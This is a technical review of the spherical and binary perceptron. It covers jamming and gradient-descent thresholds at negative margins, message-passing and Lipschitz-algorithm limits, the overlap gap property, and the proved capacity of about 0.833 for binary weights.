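| | Margin 0.5 | Margin −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Load where the final loss turns positive | about 1 | about 4.5 |
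| Replica-symmetric capacity | 0.961 | 4.77 (upper bound only) |
| Predicted contacts per weight at the transition | 0.665 | 1 |

The measured contact numbers agreed with both predictions. The measured transition at this margin, 4.5, is about 4% below the one-step capacity estimate of 4.70. Hwang and Ikeda considered it close to 4.77, a less accurate estimate. At a margin of 0.5, where gradient descent should reach capacity exactly, the measured transition was about 4% too high. With 256 weights, the error is as large as the gap, so this experiment alone does not prove that a hard region exists.

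The onset of glassiness did not stop gradient descent from finding solutions in these runs. At a margin of −0.5, the solutions begin to split into groups at a load of 3.95, but the loss still fell exponentially to zero at loads of 4 and 4.25.

Training time had a sharp peak at both transitions.

### One slow direction

Near the end of a successful run, w approaches its final position along each direction at a rate equal to the curvature in that direction, so the smallest non-zero curvature, λ₁, sets the training time. Shrinking the gradient by a factor of 10¹⁰ takes a time of about 23/λ₁, or 230/λ₁ steps of size 0.1. Hwang and Ikeda confirmed that training time is inversely proportional to λ₁ at both margins.

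If the patterns of the contacts were independent, the smallest non-zero curvature would be (1 − √c)² by the Marchenko–Pastur law, where c is the number of contacts per weight. Near c = 1 this is about δ²/4, where δ = 1 − c is the number of missing contacts per weight. In the simulations, the second-smallest non-zero curvature shrank as δ², but the smallest was well below it and shrank faster.

Two walls in a plane show how motion in one direction can become so slow. Suppose the allowed region is a wedge whose sides each make an angle of 5° with its axis, and a point on the axis just behind the tip violates both walls. The walls push the point in nearly opposite directions, and only the small remainder moves it toward the wedge. The curvature is 2 cos² 5° = 1.98 across the axis but 2 sin² 5° = 0.015 along it, so the point moves about 130 times more slowly along the axis than it would across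 it. The time to escape grows without limit as the wedge narrows.

The general argument is similar. Under gradient descent the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, |∇L|². In the final stage only the slowest direction is left, and the loss shrinks as e^(−2λ₁t), so

λ₁ = |∇L|² / (2L)

The right-hand side is the ratio of the net push on w to the violations that cause it. Above the threshold, training stops where the pushes cancel but violations remain, so the ratio is zero. Hwang and Ikeda argue that the ratio changes continuously with the load, so at the threshold λ₁ must vanish and the training time must diverge. The argument does not depend on the sign of the margin, and they expect it to hold for other models trained by gradient descent.

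To find how fast λ₁ vanishes at a negative margin, they start from a jammed state, with N contacts in perfect balance, and remove the Nδ contacts with the weakest forces. This rests on an assumption that gradient descent ends in the least stable state available for a given number of contacts. Since the density of weak forces grows as f^θ, the removed forces have a size of about δ^(1/(1+θ)). They point in unrelated directions, so the square of the net force they leave behind is proportional to their number. Therefore

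λ₁ ∝ δ × δ^(2/(1+θ)) = δ^((3+θ)/(1+θ)) ≈ δ^2.41

By this formula, halving the number of missing contacts makes training 5.3 times longer. The simulations gave an exponent of 2.55 ± 0.15, which agrees with the formula. Lerner and coworkers had earlier derived the same formula for spheres under shear.

Folena and colleagues quote a different exponent for the training time, (4 + 2θ)/(1 + θ) ≈ 3.41, from another scaling argument. They say that some simulations support this value but that precise tests are very hard. Their exponent is exactly 1 larger than the earlier one, which is about 2.41. Hwang and Ikeda's measurement is nearly six error bars away from 3.41, so the data for the perceptron itself favour 2.41.

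At a positive margin, the slowdown is easier to calculate at loads above the capacity, where the directions without contacts all have the same small positive curvature. Near the capacity, this curvature is proportional to the excess load. For a margin of 0.5, the replica-symmetric formulas give a curvature of 0.023 at a load of 1.125 and 0.0064 at a load of 1, so training takes about 3.6 times as long at the lower load.

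### Larger perceptrons

Annesi and colleagues compared gradient descent with the exact capacity they had calculated. They trained with cross-entropy and a step size of 1 for up to 2 million passes through the data. At a margin of −0.5 they used 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 weights, and at −1.5 they used 100 to 300. For each load they recorded the fraction of runs that satisfied every example.

The drop from success to failure became sharper as N grew, and at both margins it occurred clearly below the exact capacity. Annesi and colleagues plot the drop but don't give a value for the load at which it occurs. They counted any run that needed more than 2 million passes as a failure, so the threshold read from their curves may be somewhat too low. This cutoff matters most close to the threshold, where training time diverges.

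The shortfall appears whether or not the overlaps of typical solutions have a gap, so the gap cannot be its cause. Annesi and colleagues suggest that gradient descent moves toward very rare solutions and fails when it can no longer reach them.

They got the best results when they let the length of w vary during training and rescaled w only to count the violated examples. Montanari and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Their loss is ln(1 + e^(−x)), where x is an example's product with w minus κ times the length of w. Lengthening w multiplies every x by the same factor, so the loss bends more sharply around the margin. If the length grows without limit during gradient descent, the direction of w ends up satisfying every example. At a fixed length, the minimum of cross-entropy can leave some examples violated.

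Their own experiment used this loss at a margin of −1.5 with 50, 100 and 200 weights, a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 random data sets for each setting. It also showed a drop that sharpened as N increased. They list proving that gradient descent has a sharp threshold as an open problem.

### Stopping at the edge

Below the threshold, gradient descent on the quadratic hinge loss ends on the boundary of the solution region, because satisfied examples contribute no gradient and w has no momentum to carry it further in. The last violated examples approach the margin without ever reaching it, so Hwang and Ikeda still found violated examples after the loss had effectively reached zero. The number of these examples per weight rose smoothly with the load.

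Unlike gradient descent, simulated annealing ends at a random point in the interior of the solution region. The loss there is flat in every direction, so nothing opposes the random moves, and w wanders through the whole region if the cooling is slow enough. When the noise stops, w stays where it is, with no contacts.

The two methods thus reach zero loss at different kinds of weights even at a positive margin, where the solution region is convex. Folena and colleagues point out that this may matter in machine learning. Weights on the edge of that region leave many examples with no slack, so a small change to those inputs can push them below the margin.

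Above capacity at a positive margin the difference disappears, because there is only one minimum. The behaviour of gradient descent on the quadratic hinge loss across the phase diagram is then as follows:

| Margin | Load | Final loss | Contacts per weight | Approach to the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | below capacity | zero | between 0 and 1 | exponential |
| Positive | above capacity | lowest possible | αΦ(κ) | exponential |
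| Negative | below the descent threshold | zero | between 0 and 1 | exponential |
| Negative | above the descent threshold | positive | above 1 | power law (expected) |

### Ageing

The power law in the last row comes from spherical p-spin models, which are spin glasses with random interactions among groups of p variables. Physicists can solve the dynamics of these models. Folena and colleagues expect the perceptron to behave like the mixed version, which combines several values of p, so that

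L(t) − L(∞) ∝ t^(−2/3)

At this rate, cutting the remaining excess loss tenfold takes about 32 times as long as the run has already lasted. Under exponential decay, each tenfold cut would take the same additional time.

The decay has no fixed rate because the minima at negative margin are marginally stable and have curvatures arbitrarily close to zero. Hwang and Ikeda's data are consistent with this. Below the threshold, λ₁ was almost the same for 128 and 256 weights, so it should stay positive in large systems. Above the threshold, it depended strongly on the number of weights, N. Training time therefore falls on the far side of their peak at a margin of −0.5 because N is small. For infinite N, the relaxation time should be infinite everywhere above the threshold.

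A system ages when its motion depends on how long it has been running. In equilibrium, the overlap between w at two times depends only on the time between them. In an ageing system, w takes longer and longer to move the same distance but never quite stops. Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), in *Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite dimensions*, describe the motion as a descent past saddle points with fewer and fewer downhill directions, approaching a minimum without reaching one.

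Folena and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had carefully checked the power law in the perceptron. In simulations of soft spheres, the exponent was about 0.84 in two dimensions and 0.70 in three, compared with the expected 0.67. It is also uncertain whether w eventually loses all memory of its starting point, as the expected behaviour requires. In packings of spheres, the distance from the starting arrangement levels off, so some memory survives. Manacorda and Zamponi note that this level seems to rise with the number of dimensions, but their simulations did not settle whether the memory vanishes in infinite dimensions.

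### Dynamical mean-field theory

Simulations can only approach the limit of infinite N, but dynamical mean-field theory describes training in that limit by replacing the M interacting examples with a single typical one.

The slack of this typical example changes for three reasons. Its own violation pushes it up, and a random force represents the effect of all the other examples. The third reason is a memory term, which arises because earlier pushes from this example moved w, the other examples responded, and their response later affects this example's slack. The size of the random force and the strength of the memory are averages over the possible histories of the typical example. To solve the equations, one guesses these averages, generates many histories, recalculates the averages from them, and repeats until they stop changing. The solution gives the loss and the contact number at every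 time, and the overlap between the weights at any two times.

In p-spin models, the averages in the dynamical equations reduce to explicit formulas, but in the perceptron each value requires an average over whole histories. A value must be calculated for every pair of times, so training for ten times as long requires a hundred times as many values. In 2022, Folena and colleagues described solving the equations for the perceptron as an open problem. Numerical solutions for sphere packings had reached only very short times, but the ageing law describes late times.

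Manacorda and Zamponi solved part of the problem analytically. They worked with soft spheres in infinitely many dimensions and carried the results over to the perceptron in an appendix. Below the threshold, the motion dies out and so does the random force. At late times the memory depends only on the final contact number c, and its Laplace transform M(s) satisfies

M² − (1 + c + s) M + c = 0

The solution contains the square root of (1 + c + s)² − 4c, which vanishes at s = −(1 − √c)². The slowest decay rate in the theory is therefore (1 − √c)², the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. The calculation misses the isolated direction, whose smaller curvature λ₁ controls the training time in simulations. It also does not determine c, so it can't locate the threshold.

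Researchers have since solved the equations for related problems:

- *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) solves them numerically for a perceptron whose labels come from another perceptron, the teacher, and compares the solution with simulations. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) gives a derivation for the same setting.
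- Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Dynamical mean field theory for confluent tissues models and beyond*, solve them for a model of tissue in which the cells leave no gaps. Gradient descent reached zero energy even where replica symmetry is broken, as it did in Hwang and Ikeda's perceptron at loads of 4 and 4.25.
- *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version for training in discrete steps. Its equations have a unique solution, and their size does not grow with the number of weights or examples.

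None of these solutions covers random labels with a negative margin, so the threshold of the negative perceptron still rests on simulations.

### Does noise from small batches help?

Stochastic gradient descent calculates each step from a random batch of examples instead of all of them. The noise might move w out of local minima and so raise the threshold, but the published experiments do not measure such a shift.

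Baldassi and colleagues (2023) report that gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent on cross-entropy both reach much higher loads than the simpler algorithm that Montanari and colleagues analysed. The results come from experiments by Montanari and colleagues, who used full gradients at a margin of −1.5 and batches of 1,000 examples at −3. Full gradients were too slow at −3 because perceptrons with 25 to 100 weights need loads above 1,000 to come near capacity there, which means up to about 100,000 examples.

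At a margin of −3, with 400 data sets per setting, stochastic gradient descent stopped finding solutions at a load between the proven lower and upper bounds on the capacity. Montanari and colleagues therefore could not rule out that it finds solutions all the way to capacity at this margin. The result gives little information about the effect of gradient noise, since nobody knows at what load descent with full gradients would have stopped.

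The example with three patterns on a circle suggests that noise alone is not enough to escape a local minimum. When the required cosine is −0.5, gradient descent can get stuck at 45°, where the pushes from the patterns at 180° and 270° cancel. A batch with only one of these patterns moves w away from 45°. But below 30° only the pattern at 180° is violated, and it pushes w back up, while above 60° only the pattern at 270° is violated, and it pushes w back down. With small steps, w jitters between 30° and 60° forever. It can escape only if a single step carries it over the peak at 0° or 90°. In thousands of dimensions there are many more ways out of a minimum, so we can't infer from the circle how much noise helps a large perceptron.

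### The threshold depends on the path

Even without noise, details of the descent can change where it ends. Computers cannot run gradient descent in continuous time (*Statistical physics of complex systems*). Bautista and Corwin (2025), in *Numerically Discovered Inherent States are Always Protocol Dependent in Jammed Packings*, looked for the largest time step that still leads soft spheres to the same minimum as continuous-time descent. They conclude that the minima found by computers always depend on the procedure. *Glass and jamming transitions in a random organization model* finds a line of jamming densities that depend on how the packing was prepared, whereas earlier work had proposed a single density.

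Folena, Charbonneau and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry of jamming algorithms in the random Lorentz gas*, compared several algorithms on a single ball among random point obstacles in flat space. The ball grows as long as it has room. The ball's density is the average number of obstacles in a randomly placed ball of the same size, divided by the number of dimensions d.

The greedy algorithm always moves the ball in the direction that lets it grow fastest. The ball first moves straight away from the nearest obstacle until a second one is equally close. It then stays equally far from both until it meets a third, and so on until it touches d + 1 obstacles. If its centre lies inside the shape whose corners are these obstacles (a triangle in two dimensions), the ball is jammed. Otherwise it keeps growing in the fastest direction until it reaches the next point where it touches d + 1 obstacles.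 Only about one in 2^(d−1) of these points is jammed, so in high dimensions the ball passes through many of them. A reluctant algorithm instead takes the path of slowest growth at each point.

The reluctant algorithm took more steps and reached a higher density in every dimension above two, and its lead grew with the number of dimensions, d. The 2024 preprint of the work, *Jamming the Random Lorentz Gas*, extrapolates to densities of 2.73 for the greedy algorithm and 2.94 for the reluctant one in infinitely many dimensions. These numbers assume that the correction for finite d shrinks as d^(−1/3). If it shrinks as d^(−1/2), the greedy value becomes 2.49, and if it shrinks as d^(−1/4), 3.09. So the order of the two algorithms is much better established than either density. The densities do not translate into loads for the perceptron, whose obstacles are nearly flat.

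Both algorithms reach much denser states than picking a jammed state uniformly at random, which gives an average density of 1 in every dimension. Denser states attract the ball from a larger volume of starting points, so the algorithms reach them more often. Starting from an equilibrated state that is already dense also leads to a denser final state.

The forces at jamming, by contrast, hardly depend on the algorithm. In 4 to 32 dimensions, the distributions of the four weakest forces were nearly the same for the greedy algorithm, the reluctant algorithm, a method based on linear programming, and jammed states picked at random. In simulations of up to 96 dimensions, weak forces followed the power law with exponent 0.423 that the replica calculation predicts for the perceptron. The corresponding power law for small gaps did not appear in these simulations, which fits earlier evidence that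 it emerges only in larger systems.

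## Is the hard region a limit of gradient descent or of every efficient algorithm?

At mildly negative margins, the hard region is probably a limit of gradient descent, since a better algorithm should find solutions at every load up to the capacity. At more negative margins, algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data probably cannot find solutions in part of the region. Nobody has proved that any part of it is hard for all efficient algorithms, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a power of the number of weights.

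### A linear program with an exact threshold

Montanari and colleagues analysed an algorithm simple enough that they could prove exactly where it stops working. At a negative margin the zero vector satisfies all M constraints, so an algorithm can start at the centre of the sphere and search outward for a solution on the surface. Their algorithm picks a random direction v and finds the w that reaches farthest along v, subject to the M constraints and a length of at most √N. This problem is convex, so standard solvers handle it efficiently. If the resulting w has length √N, it is a solution.

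For large N, the method almost surely succeeds at loads below 1/Φ(κ) and fails above that. Counting contacts, the examples with zero slack, gives the same threshold. If w stops short of the surface, at length r√N, it sits at a corner of the allowed region and has N contacts. Its products with the examples are distributed like those of a random vector of that length, except that all products below the margin move up to it, so a fraction Φ(κ/r) of the examples are contacts. Setting αΦ(κ/r) = 1 gives r, which reaches 1 when the load is 1/Φ(κ).

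The linear program's threshold is 3.24 at a margin of −0.5 and 15.0 at −1.5, compared with one-step capacities of 4.70 and 36.6. At a margin of −0.5 and a load of 4, its solution w gets only 74% of the way to the surface, and stretching w to reach the surface lowers its margin to −0.67. Franz and Parisi reached a margin of about −0.43 at this load by minimising the quadratic hinge loss, so the linear program is much weaker than descent.

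Montanari and colleagues also proved lower and upper bounds on the capacity. The two bounds come together at very negative margins, where

α_c(κ) ≈ ln|κ| / Φ(κ)

The replica-symmetric formula grows as κ²/(2Φ(κ)), which is roughly 20 times too high at a margin of −10.

The lower bound comes from the second moment method, which proves that solutions exist by showing that their number varies little from one data set to the next. A plain count varies too much because solutions have positive inner products with the patterns on average, and so lean toward the sum of the patterns. Montanari and colleagues therefore weight each solution by e^(−cS), where S is the sum of its inner products, and choose c so that the weighted inner products average zero. This removes the lean, so two solutions drawn with these weights are typically perpendicular.

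Solutions therefore exist at loads up to ln|κ| times the linear program's threshold. This factor grows slowly but without limit as κ becomes more negative, and it corresponds to a small difference in margin. At a margin of −10, the capacity is about 2.3 times the threshold, but at that higher load the linear program still finds weights with a margin of about −10.08. The gap is not specific to random labels, since it remains, with half this factor, when a noisy linear rule generates the labels.

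*Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* (El Alaoui and Sellke, 2020) cites an efficient algorithm whose guarantee holds for arbitrary patterns of length √N, not only random ones. For loads α of at least 16, it reaches a margin near −√(2 ln α), which is −3.03 at α = 100. The linear program reaches −2.33 at this load if the patterns are random.

### Following the groups of solutions outward

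El Alaoui and Sellke's own algorithm uses approximate message passing. In each round, it computes the product of w with every example, converts each product into a push, and adds up the pushes to update w. Gradient descent does the same, but message passing also subtracts the memory term of dynamical mean-field theory, which is the part of an example's new product that comes from its own earlier pushes. For large N, the weights and the corrected products then behave like Gaussian variables, and a short recursion gives their variances in every round, so theorists can predict the result without running the algorithm.

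Incremental message passing takes many small steps of this kind, guided by the nested groups of solutions. If two random solutions from a group have overlap q, the group's average has length √(qN), because its squared length is the average inner product over all pairs. The average of all the solutions therefore lies nearest the centre of the sphere, the averages of smaller groups lie farther out, and the solutions lie on the surface. Connecting each group's average to those of its subgroups gives a tree that branches outward.

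Ordinary message passing finds the root of this tree, and the incremental steps then move outward along a branch. Each step is perpendicular to w and to the steps before it, and increases the squared length of w by the same small amount. The walk ends at the average of one of the smallest groups. A final convex optimisation removes the remaining small violations.

The average of a group of solutions satisfies every example, because its product with an example is the average of the solutions' products, which are all at least κ√N. But it lies inside the sphere, and stretching it to the surface lowers its margin. At a margin of −0.5 and a load near 3.95, the overlap within a group is about 0.90, so the stretched vector has a margin of −0.5/√0.90 = −0.527. Close to capacity, this overlap approaches 1 and stretching barely lowers the margin. At lower loads, one can raise the required margin until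 the load is just below capacity and run the algorithm there, so that the extra margin offsets the loss from stretching.

El Alaoui and Sellke prove that the walk succeeds if the overlaps between random pairs of solutions fill a range with no gaps. There are then groups of solutions of every size in that range, so the walk can always reach the average of the next group in a small step. If the overlaps have a gap, the walk needs a long jump to reach the averages beyond it, and the equations that set the size and direction of the steps no longer hold. For a given accuracy, the running time is proportional to MN, the number of entries in the data.

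This result is conditional. The algorithm takes the solution of Parisi's equations as an input, and El Alaoui and Sellke do not prove that any negative margin and load meet the no-gap condition. They also expect, without proof, that the overlap within the smallest groups approaches 1 at capacity. Replica calculations support both assumptions. At a margin of −0.5, the calculations show no gap, so incremental message passing should reach the capacity of about 4.70, whereas gradient descent stops at a clearly lower load.

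### When a gap opens

The no-gap condition fails at more negative margins, such as −1.4, when the load is close to capacity. Annesi and colleagues located the boundary by solving the replica equations at a fixed margin while raising the load. The solution is a curve q(x), where x is the fraction of random pairs whose overlap is below q, so q(x) can never decrease. At a high enough load, the calculated slope at the lower end of the range becomes negative, which is impossible for a real distribution, so the overlaps must jump across a gap.

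Some problems with a gap can still be solved through a harder problem that has none. Raising the margin or adding examples never creates new solutions, so any w that solves the harder problem also solves the original one. For example, to reach a margin of −1.5 at a load of 18, one can aim for −1.27, where there is no gap. The spare margin covers the stretch as long as the overlap within the smallest groups is at least (1.27/1.5)² = 0.72.

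Annesi and colleagues write (κ*, α*) for the point where the boundary meets the capacity line. The method covers every problem with a margin below κ* and a load below α*, including some whose typical solutions have a gap. It fails near capacity at margins below κ*, because the slightly harder problems there also have a gap or no solutions.

### The overlap gap property

The solvable cases show that a gap among typical solutions does not by itself make a problem hard. The overlap gap property is a stronger condition, which requires two values q₁ < q₂ such that no two solutions, however rare, have an overlap between q₁ and q₂. A gap among typical solutions still allows rare pairs whose overlaps fall inside it, and an algorithm may find those rare solutions. In the perceptron with binary weights, typical solutions have a gap at every load, but theorists expect the overlap gap property only at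 high loads.

David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan introduced the overlap gap property to find the limits of local algorithms on random networks. It prevents any algorithm whose output changes smoothly with the data from reliably finding solutions. Suppose such an algorithm runs on two data sets whose entries have correlation p. At p = 1 the data sets are identical, so the two outputs have overlap 1. At p = 0 they are unrelated, and we assume that the outputs have an overlap below q₁. The overlap changes smoothly as p falls from 1 to 0, so at some p it lies between q₁ and q₂. If no solution for one data set can have an overlap in that range with a solution for the other, at least one of the outputs is not a solution. Since both data sets follow the same distribution, the algorithm must fail on at least half of all data sets, up to small corrections.

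This argument requires a gap in the overlaps between solutions of two different data sets, at every correlation p between the data sets, which is a stronger condition than a gap within one data set. It also requires solutions for unrelated data sets to have low overlap. Otherwise an algorithm could avoid the gap by returning nearly the same weights for every data set.

Some easy problems also have the overlap gap property, which weakens it as a sign of hardness. Suppose N unknown bits must satisfy a list of random equations, each stating whether the sum of three of the bits is even or odd. Gaussian elimination solves such a system whenever it has a solution. When the number of equations is close to the largest that typically allows a solution, any two solutions differ either in very few bits or in a sizeable fraction of them. Elimination still succeeds because it is not smooth, meaning that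 changing one equation can change a large part of its answer. Finding a near-shortest route through a random network is another easy problem with such a gap. The overlap gap property is therefore evidence against smooth algorithms only. For the perceptron with a negative margin, nobody knows a shortcut comparable to elimination.

### The exact limit for smooth algorithms

Huang and colleagues worked out exactly what Lipschitz algorithms can achieve. For these algorithms, changing the data by a Euclidean distance d changes w by a distance of at most Ld, where L can be any constant that does not grow with N. Message passing and many gradient-based methods are Lipschitz.

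For an algorithm with Lipschitz constant L, the average overlap between its outputs on two data sets rises with their correlation p at a rate of at most L². With L = 10, for example, increasing p by 0.001 raises the average overlap by at most 0.1. For large N, almost every pair of outputs has an overlap close to this average. These two facts make the sliding argument precise.

However, comparing two outputs at a time may not give the exact limit. Huang and Sellke had earlier developed a version of this argument that considers a whole tree of correlated data sets, for which the outputs of a Lipschitz algorithm also form a tree. No Lipschitz algorithm can find a good solution unless a tree of good solutions exists, and when one does, incremental message passing can follow it.

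In the 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues ask which distributions of the M products a Lipschitz algorithm can produce. In a solution, every product is at least the margin κ. The slacks are the products minus κ, so the answer also determines which distributions of slacks such an algorithm can produce.

Their proof reveals the data gradually from time t = 0 to t = 1, as if noise were clearing. At each moment, they take the algorithm's expected final output given the data so far and follow its product with one example. For large N, this product moves along a random path X(t):

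dX = √(p′) b dt + √((tp)′) σ dB

Here B is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and a prime means the derivative with respect to t. The drift b raises or lowers the product. The factor σ scales the random steps and equals 1 when the algorithm does not rescale them. The function p(t) is the correlation between two data sets at which the algorithm's outputs on them have overlap t.

An algorithm can choose b and σ for each example according to its path so far, subject to a budget at every time t:

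E[ b² + ((tp)′/p) (σ − 1)² ] ≤ 1/α

where E is the average over the examples. The average squared interference with an example's path cannot exceed the number of weights per example, so an algorithm with more examples to handle has less influence on each. Choosing b, σ and p to obtain the best final distribution is a stochastic control problem, the kind of problem that arises in steering a rocket through random gusts with limited fuel. Lipschitz algorithms can attain exactly the distributions of X(1) that are possible within the budget, along with the limits of such distributions.

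One simple way to use the budget is to add up all the patterns and rescale the sum to length √N. Two data sets with correlation p then give outputs with overlap p, so p(t) = t. This puts the whole budget into a constant drift b = 1/√α and leaves σ at 1. The products are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 1/√α, which is 0.5 at a load of 4. Calculating the average product directly from the sum gives the same value.

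The other strategy sets p = 1 throughout, which removes the drift. Each path diffuses until it hits κ, where σ drops to 0 and the path freezes, so no product ends below the margin. Without freezing, a fraction Φ(κ) of the paths would end below κ, and an equal fraction would touch κ but end above it, so a fraction 2Φ(κ) freeze. Each frozen path uses 1 unit of the budget, so the budget suffices at loads up to 1/(2Φ(κ)), half the threshold of the linear program. For a load of 4, this gives a margin of −1.15.

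| Method | Margin at load 4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing paths at the margin | −1.15 | theorem on Lipschitz algorithms |
| Linear program | −0.67 | proof |
| Minimising the quadratic hinge loss | −0.43 | simulation with up to 400 weights |
| Replica-symmetric formula | −0.405 | proof that no w can do better |

The freezing strategy is clearly far from optimal. A better one would presumably slow paths down before they reach the margin and also add a drift.

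To show that the budget is the only restriction, Huang and colleagues built a version of incremental message passing that can carry out any strategy within it. Earlier versions use only the final data, but this one generates a sequence of noisy copies from the data, as the proof does, and works through them in order. Its running time grows as N² for a given accuracy. For any bounded, continuous score averaged over the examples, it comes as close as desired to the best score the control problem allows. The probability that a Lipschitz algorithm beats that score by a fixed amount shrinks exponentially with N.

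Montanari and Zhou (2025) independently arrived at a similar control problem in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*. Their algorithm starts with ordinary message passing and continues with incremental steps that correspond to p = 1. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this algorithm is as powerful as their own. Montanari and Zhou prove what their algorithm achieves and expect it to be optimal, but do not prove that other algorithms cannot do better.

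Montanari and Zhou also rewrote the control problem as a formula that closely resembles Parisi's, which connects it to the gap. Parisi's formula gives the best possible score as a minimum over non-decreasing functions, which describe how overlaps are distributed. The algorithm's formula takes the minimum over a larger set that includes decreasing functions, so its value is equal or lower. Montanari and Zhou expect the two values to agree if the overlaps have no gap. If there is a gap, the algorithm still achieves a definite score, but one would expect it to fall short of the best.

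By this reasoning, Lipschitz algorithms should reach capacity at a margin of −0.5 and fall short of it at −1.4. But no numerical threshold is available yet for these algorithms at negative margins. Huang and colleagues express the answer in terms of the control problem. They leave the thresholds for satisfying every example to a companion paper, which they listed as in preparation in September 2026. They say this paper analyses the symmetric perceptron, in which every product must lie between −κ and κ for a positive κ.

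*Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Solving Random Polynomial Equations* (Montanari and Subag, 2026) studies a related problem, solving systems of random polynomial equations whose unknowns form a point on a sphere. For some types of polynomial, exact solutions almost surely exist, yet the output of any Lipschitz algorithm has a total squared error of at least a fixed fraction of that of a point picked without looking at the equations. An earlier algorithm by Montanari and Subag matches this limit. The hardness proof requires only that the overlap between an algorithm's outputs on correlated systems be nearly the same every time, so it also applies to algorithms that are not strictly Lipschitz.

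### What remains open for gradient descent

Gradient descent on a smooth loss is a Lipschitz algorithm if the number of steps stays fixed as N grows. Each step may amplify a small change in the data, so the upper bound on L can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An amplification of 1% per step compounds to a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. The true sensitivity may be much smaller, but even this bound does not depend on N. Gradient descent on a smooth loss therefore cannot beat the best strategy in the control problem in any fixed number of steps. The argument does not directly cover the linear hinge, because a tiny change in the data can trigger the jump in its force at zero slack.

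Practical runs are often much longer, and training time diverges near the gradient-descent threshold. If the number of steps has to grow with N, no single Lipschitz constant L works for all sizes, and the theorem no longer applies. Very long runs might therefore find solutions at loads where every Lipschitz algorithm fails. The noise in stochastic gradient descent could also have effects in these runs that it does not have over a fixed number of steps.

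The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent does as well as the best Lipschitz algorithm either, and at a margin of −0.5 gradient descent appears to do worse. Message passing has the advantage of using the statistics of the data, because its steps come from equations solved in advance for Gaussian patterns at a particular load and margin, while gradient descent uses only the examples.

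## What changes when the weights are binary?

A perceptron is binary if each of its weights must be +1 or −1. Its N weights have 2^N possible settings, which are the corners of an N-dimensional cube, and a solution is a corner that satisfies every example. The slack is defined as before. Gradient descent cannot train a binary perceptron directly, because the smallest possible change is to flip one weight.

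*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons to study binary weights. Experiments suggest that a biological synapse stores only one to five bits, and machine-learning hardware could be simpler if weights took only a few values. But the training problem is harder. It is non-convex at every margin and, in the worst case, intractable even for a single layer.

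### A capacity of 0.833

At zero margin, any fixed choice of binary weights satisfies each random example with probability ½. With N weights and M examples, the average number of solutions is therefore 2^N × 2^−M, which drops below 1 when the load M/N exceeds 1, so the capacity is at most 1. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method to predict a capacity of about 0.833. At that capacity, a perceptron with 1,000 binary weights can fit about 833 random examples, compared with 2,000 for continuous weights.

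The average number of solutions is misleading for the same reason as the average volume in Gardner's problem. Solutions resemble one another because they lean toward the sum of the patterns. Some new examples therefore remove few of them, and others remove most. Keeping 25% and then 75% of the solutions leaves 19%, while halving them twice would leave 25%. At a load of 0.833, the examples have reduced 2^N solutions to almost none, so each has divided their number by about 2.3 on average instead of 2.

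Mathematicians took more than three decades to prove the predicted capacity of 0.833. Early proofs showed only that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1. Jian Ding and Nike Sun then proved that solutions exist below 0.833. They used message passing to estimate the average of all solutions, and counted only the binary weight vectors in a prescribed position relative to that estimate. This removes the effect of the direction that solutions share, so the count varies much less from one data set to the next.

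A proof that no solutions exist above 0.833 must count every corner. Huang (2024), in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, therefore reversed the order by first picking a centre and then generating random data with that centre. He showed that an event with exponentially small probability for such data is also very unlikely for ordinary random data. Counting solutions then reduces to an optimisation over two variables.

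Each proof depended on the unproved numerical condition that an explicit function never rises above zero. Ding and Sun's function has one variable, and Huang's has two and extends over the whole plane. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions with interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed bounds on every rounding error. The main obstacle was that a finite number of checks cannot cover an infinite plane, so Shmalo changed variables to map the plane into a bounded region. The calculation completes the proof and places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

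### Why there is no gradual jamming

With continuous weights at zero margin, the solution region contracts to a point at capacity. In the binary perceptron, the number of solutions falls to zero while the solutions stay far apart. According to Shmalo's computed constants, the typical overlap between two solutions at capacity is 0.564, so they differ in about 22% of their weights.

The arguments about contacts and forces at jamming do not apply to binary weights. They rely on tiny movements of w that open one contact while keeping the others closed, and a binary w cannot move by tiny amounts.

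### Frozen solutions

Almost every solution of the binary perceptron is isolated, meaning that reaching another solution requires flipping a sizeable fraction of the weights. Physicists call this strong freezing.

Suppose a perceptron has 10,000 binary weights and 5,000 examples whose inputs are all ±1, with a margin of zero. The products ξ·w are even, and flipping one weight changes each of them by 2. The replica-symmetric equations imply that a typical solution has about 100 examples with a product of exactly 0, the lowest value allowed. A flip pushes each of these examples to −2 with probability ½, so it leaves all of them correctly classified with probability about 2^−100. With only 10,000 weights to flip, there is almost certainly no other solution one flip away.

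Flipping more weights gives more candidates, but it also moves the products further. With k flips, the probability that a candidate still satisfies every constraint falls roughly as e^(−c√(Nk)), where c is a constant. This decrease outweighs the growing number of candidates as long as k is a small enough fraction of N.

Freezing at low loads is unusual. In random satisfiability and graph colouring, freezing appears only when there are enough constraints, and it is partial because some variables appear in no constraint and can take any value. In the perceptron, every example involves every weight, so flipping any weight changes the weight vector's dot product with every example.

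Krauth and Mézard's calculation pointed to frozen solutions, and physicists sharpened the prediction in 2013 and 2014. Will Perkins and Changji Xu, and separately Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly, first proved it for the symmetric binary perceptron, in which each product must lie between −κ√N and κ√N. Both proofs rely on the number of solutions staying close to its average, which does not happen in the original model.

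*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (October 2026) proves that almost all solutions of the original binary perceptron are isolated, at every margin and every positive load. For large N, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√N), all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips, where c and δ are positive constants that depend on the load and margin.

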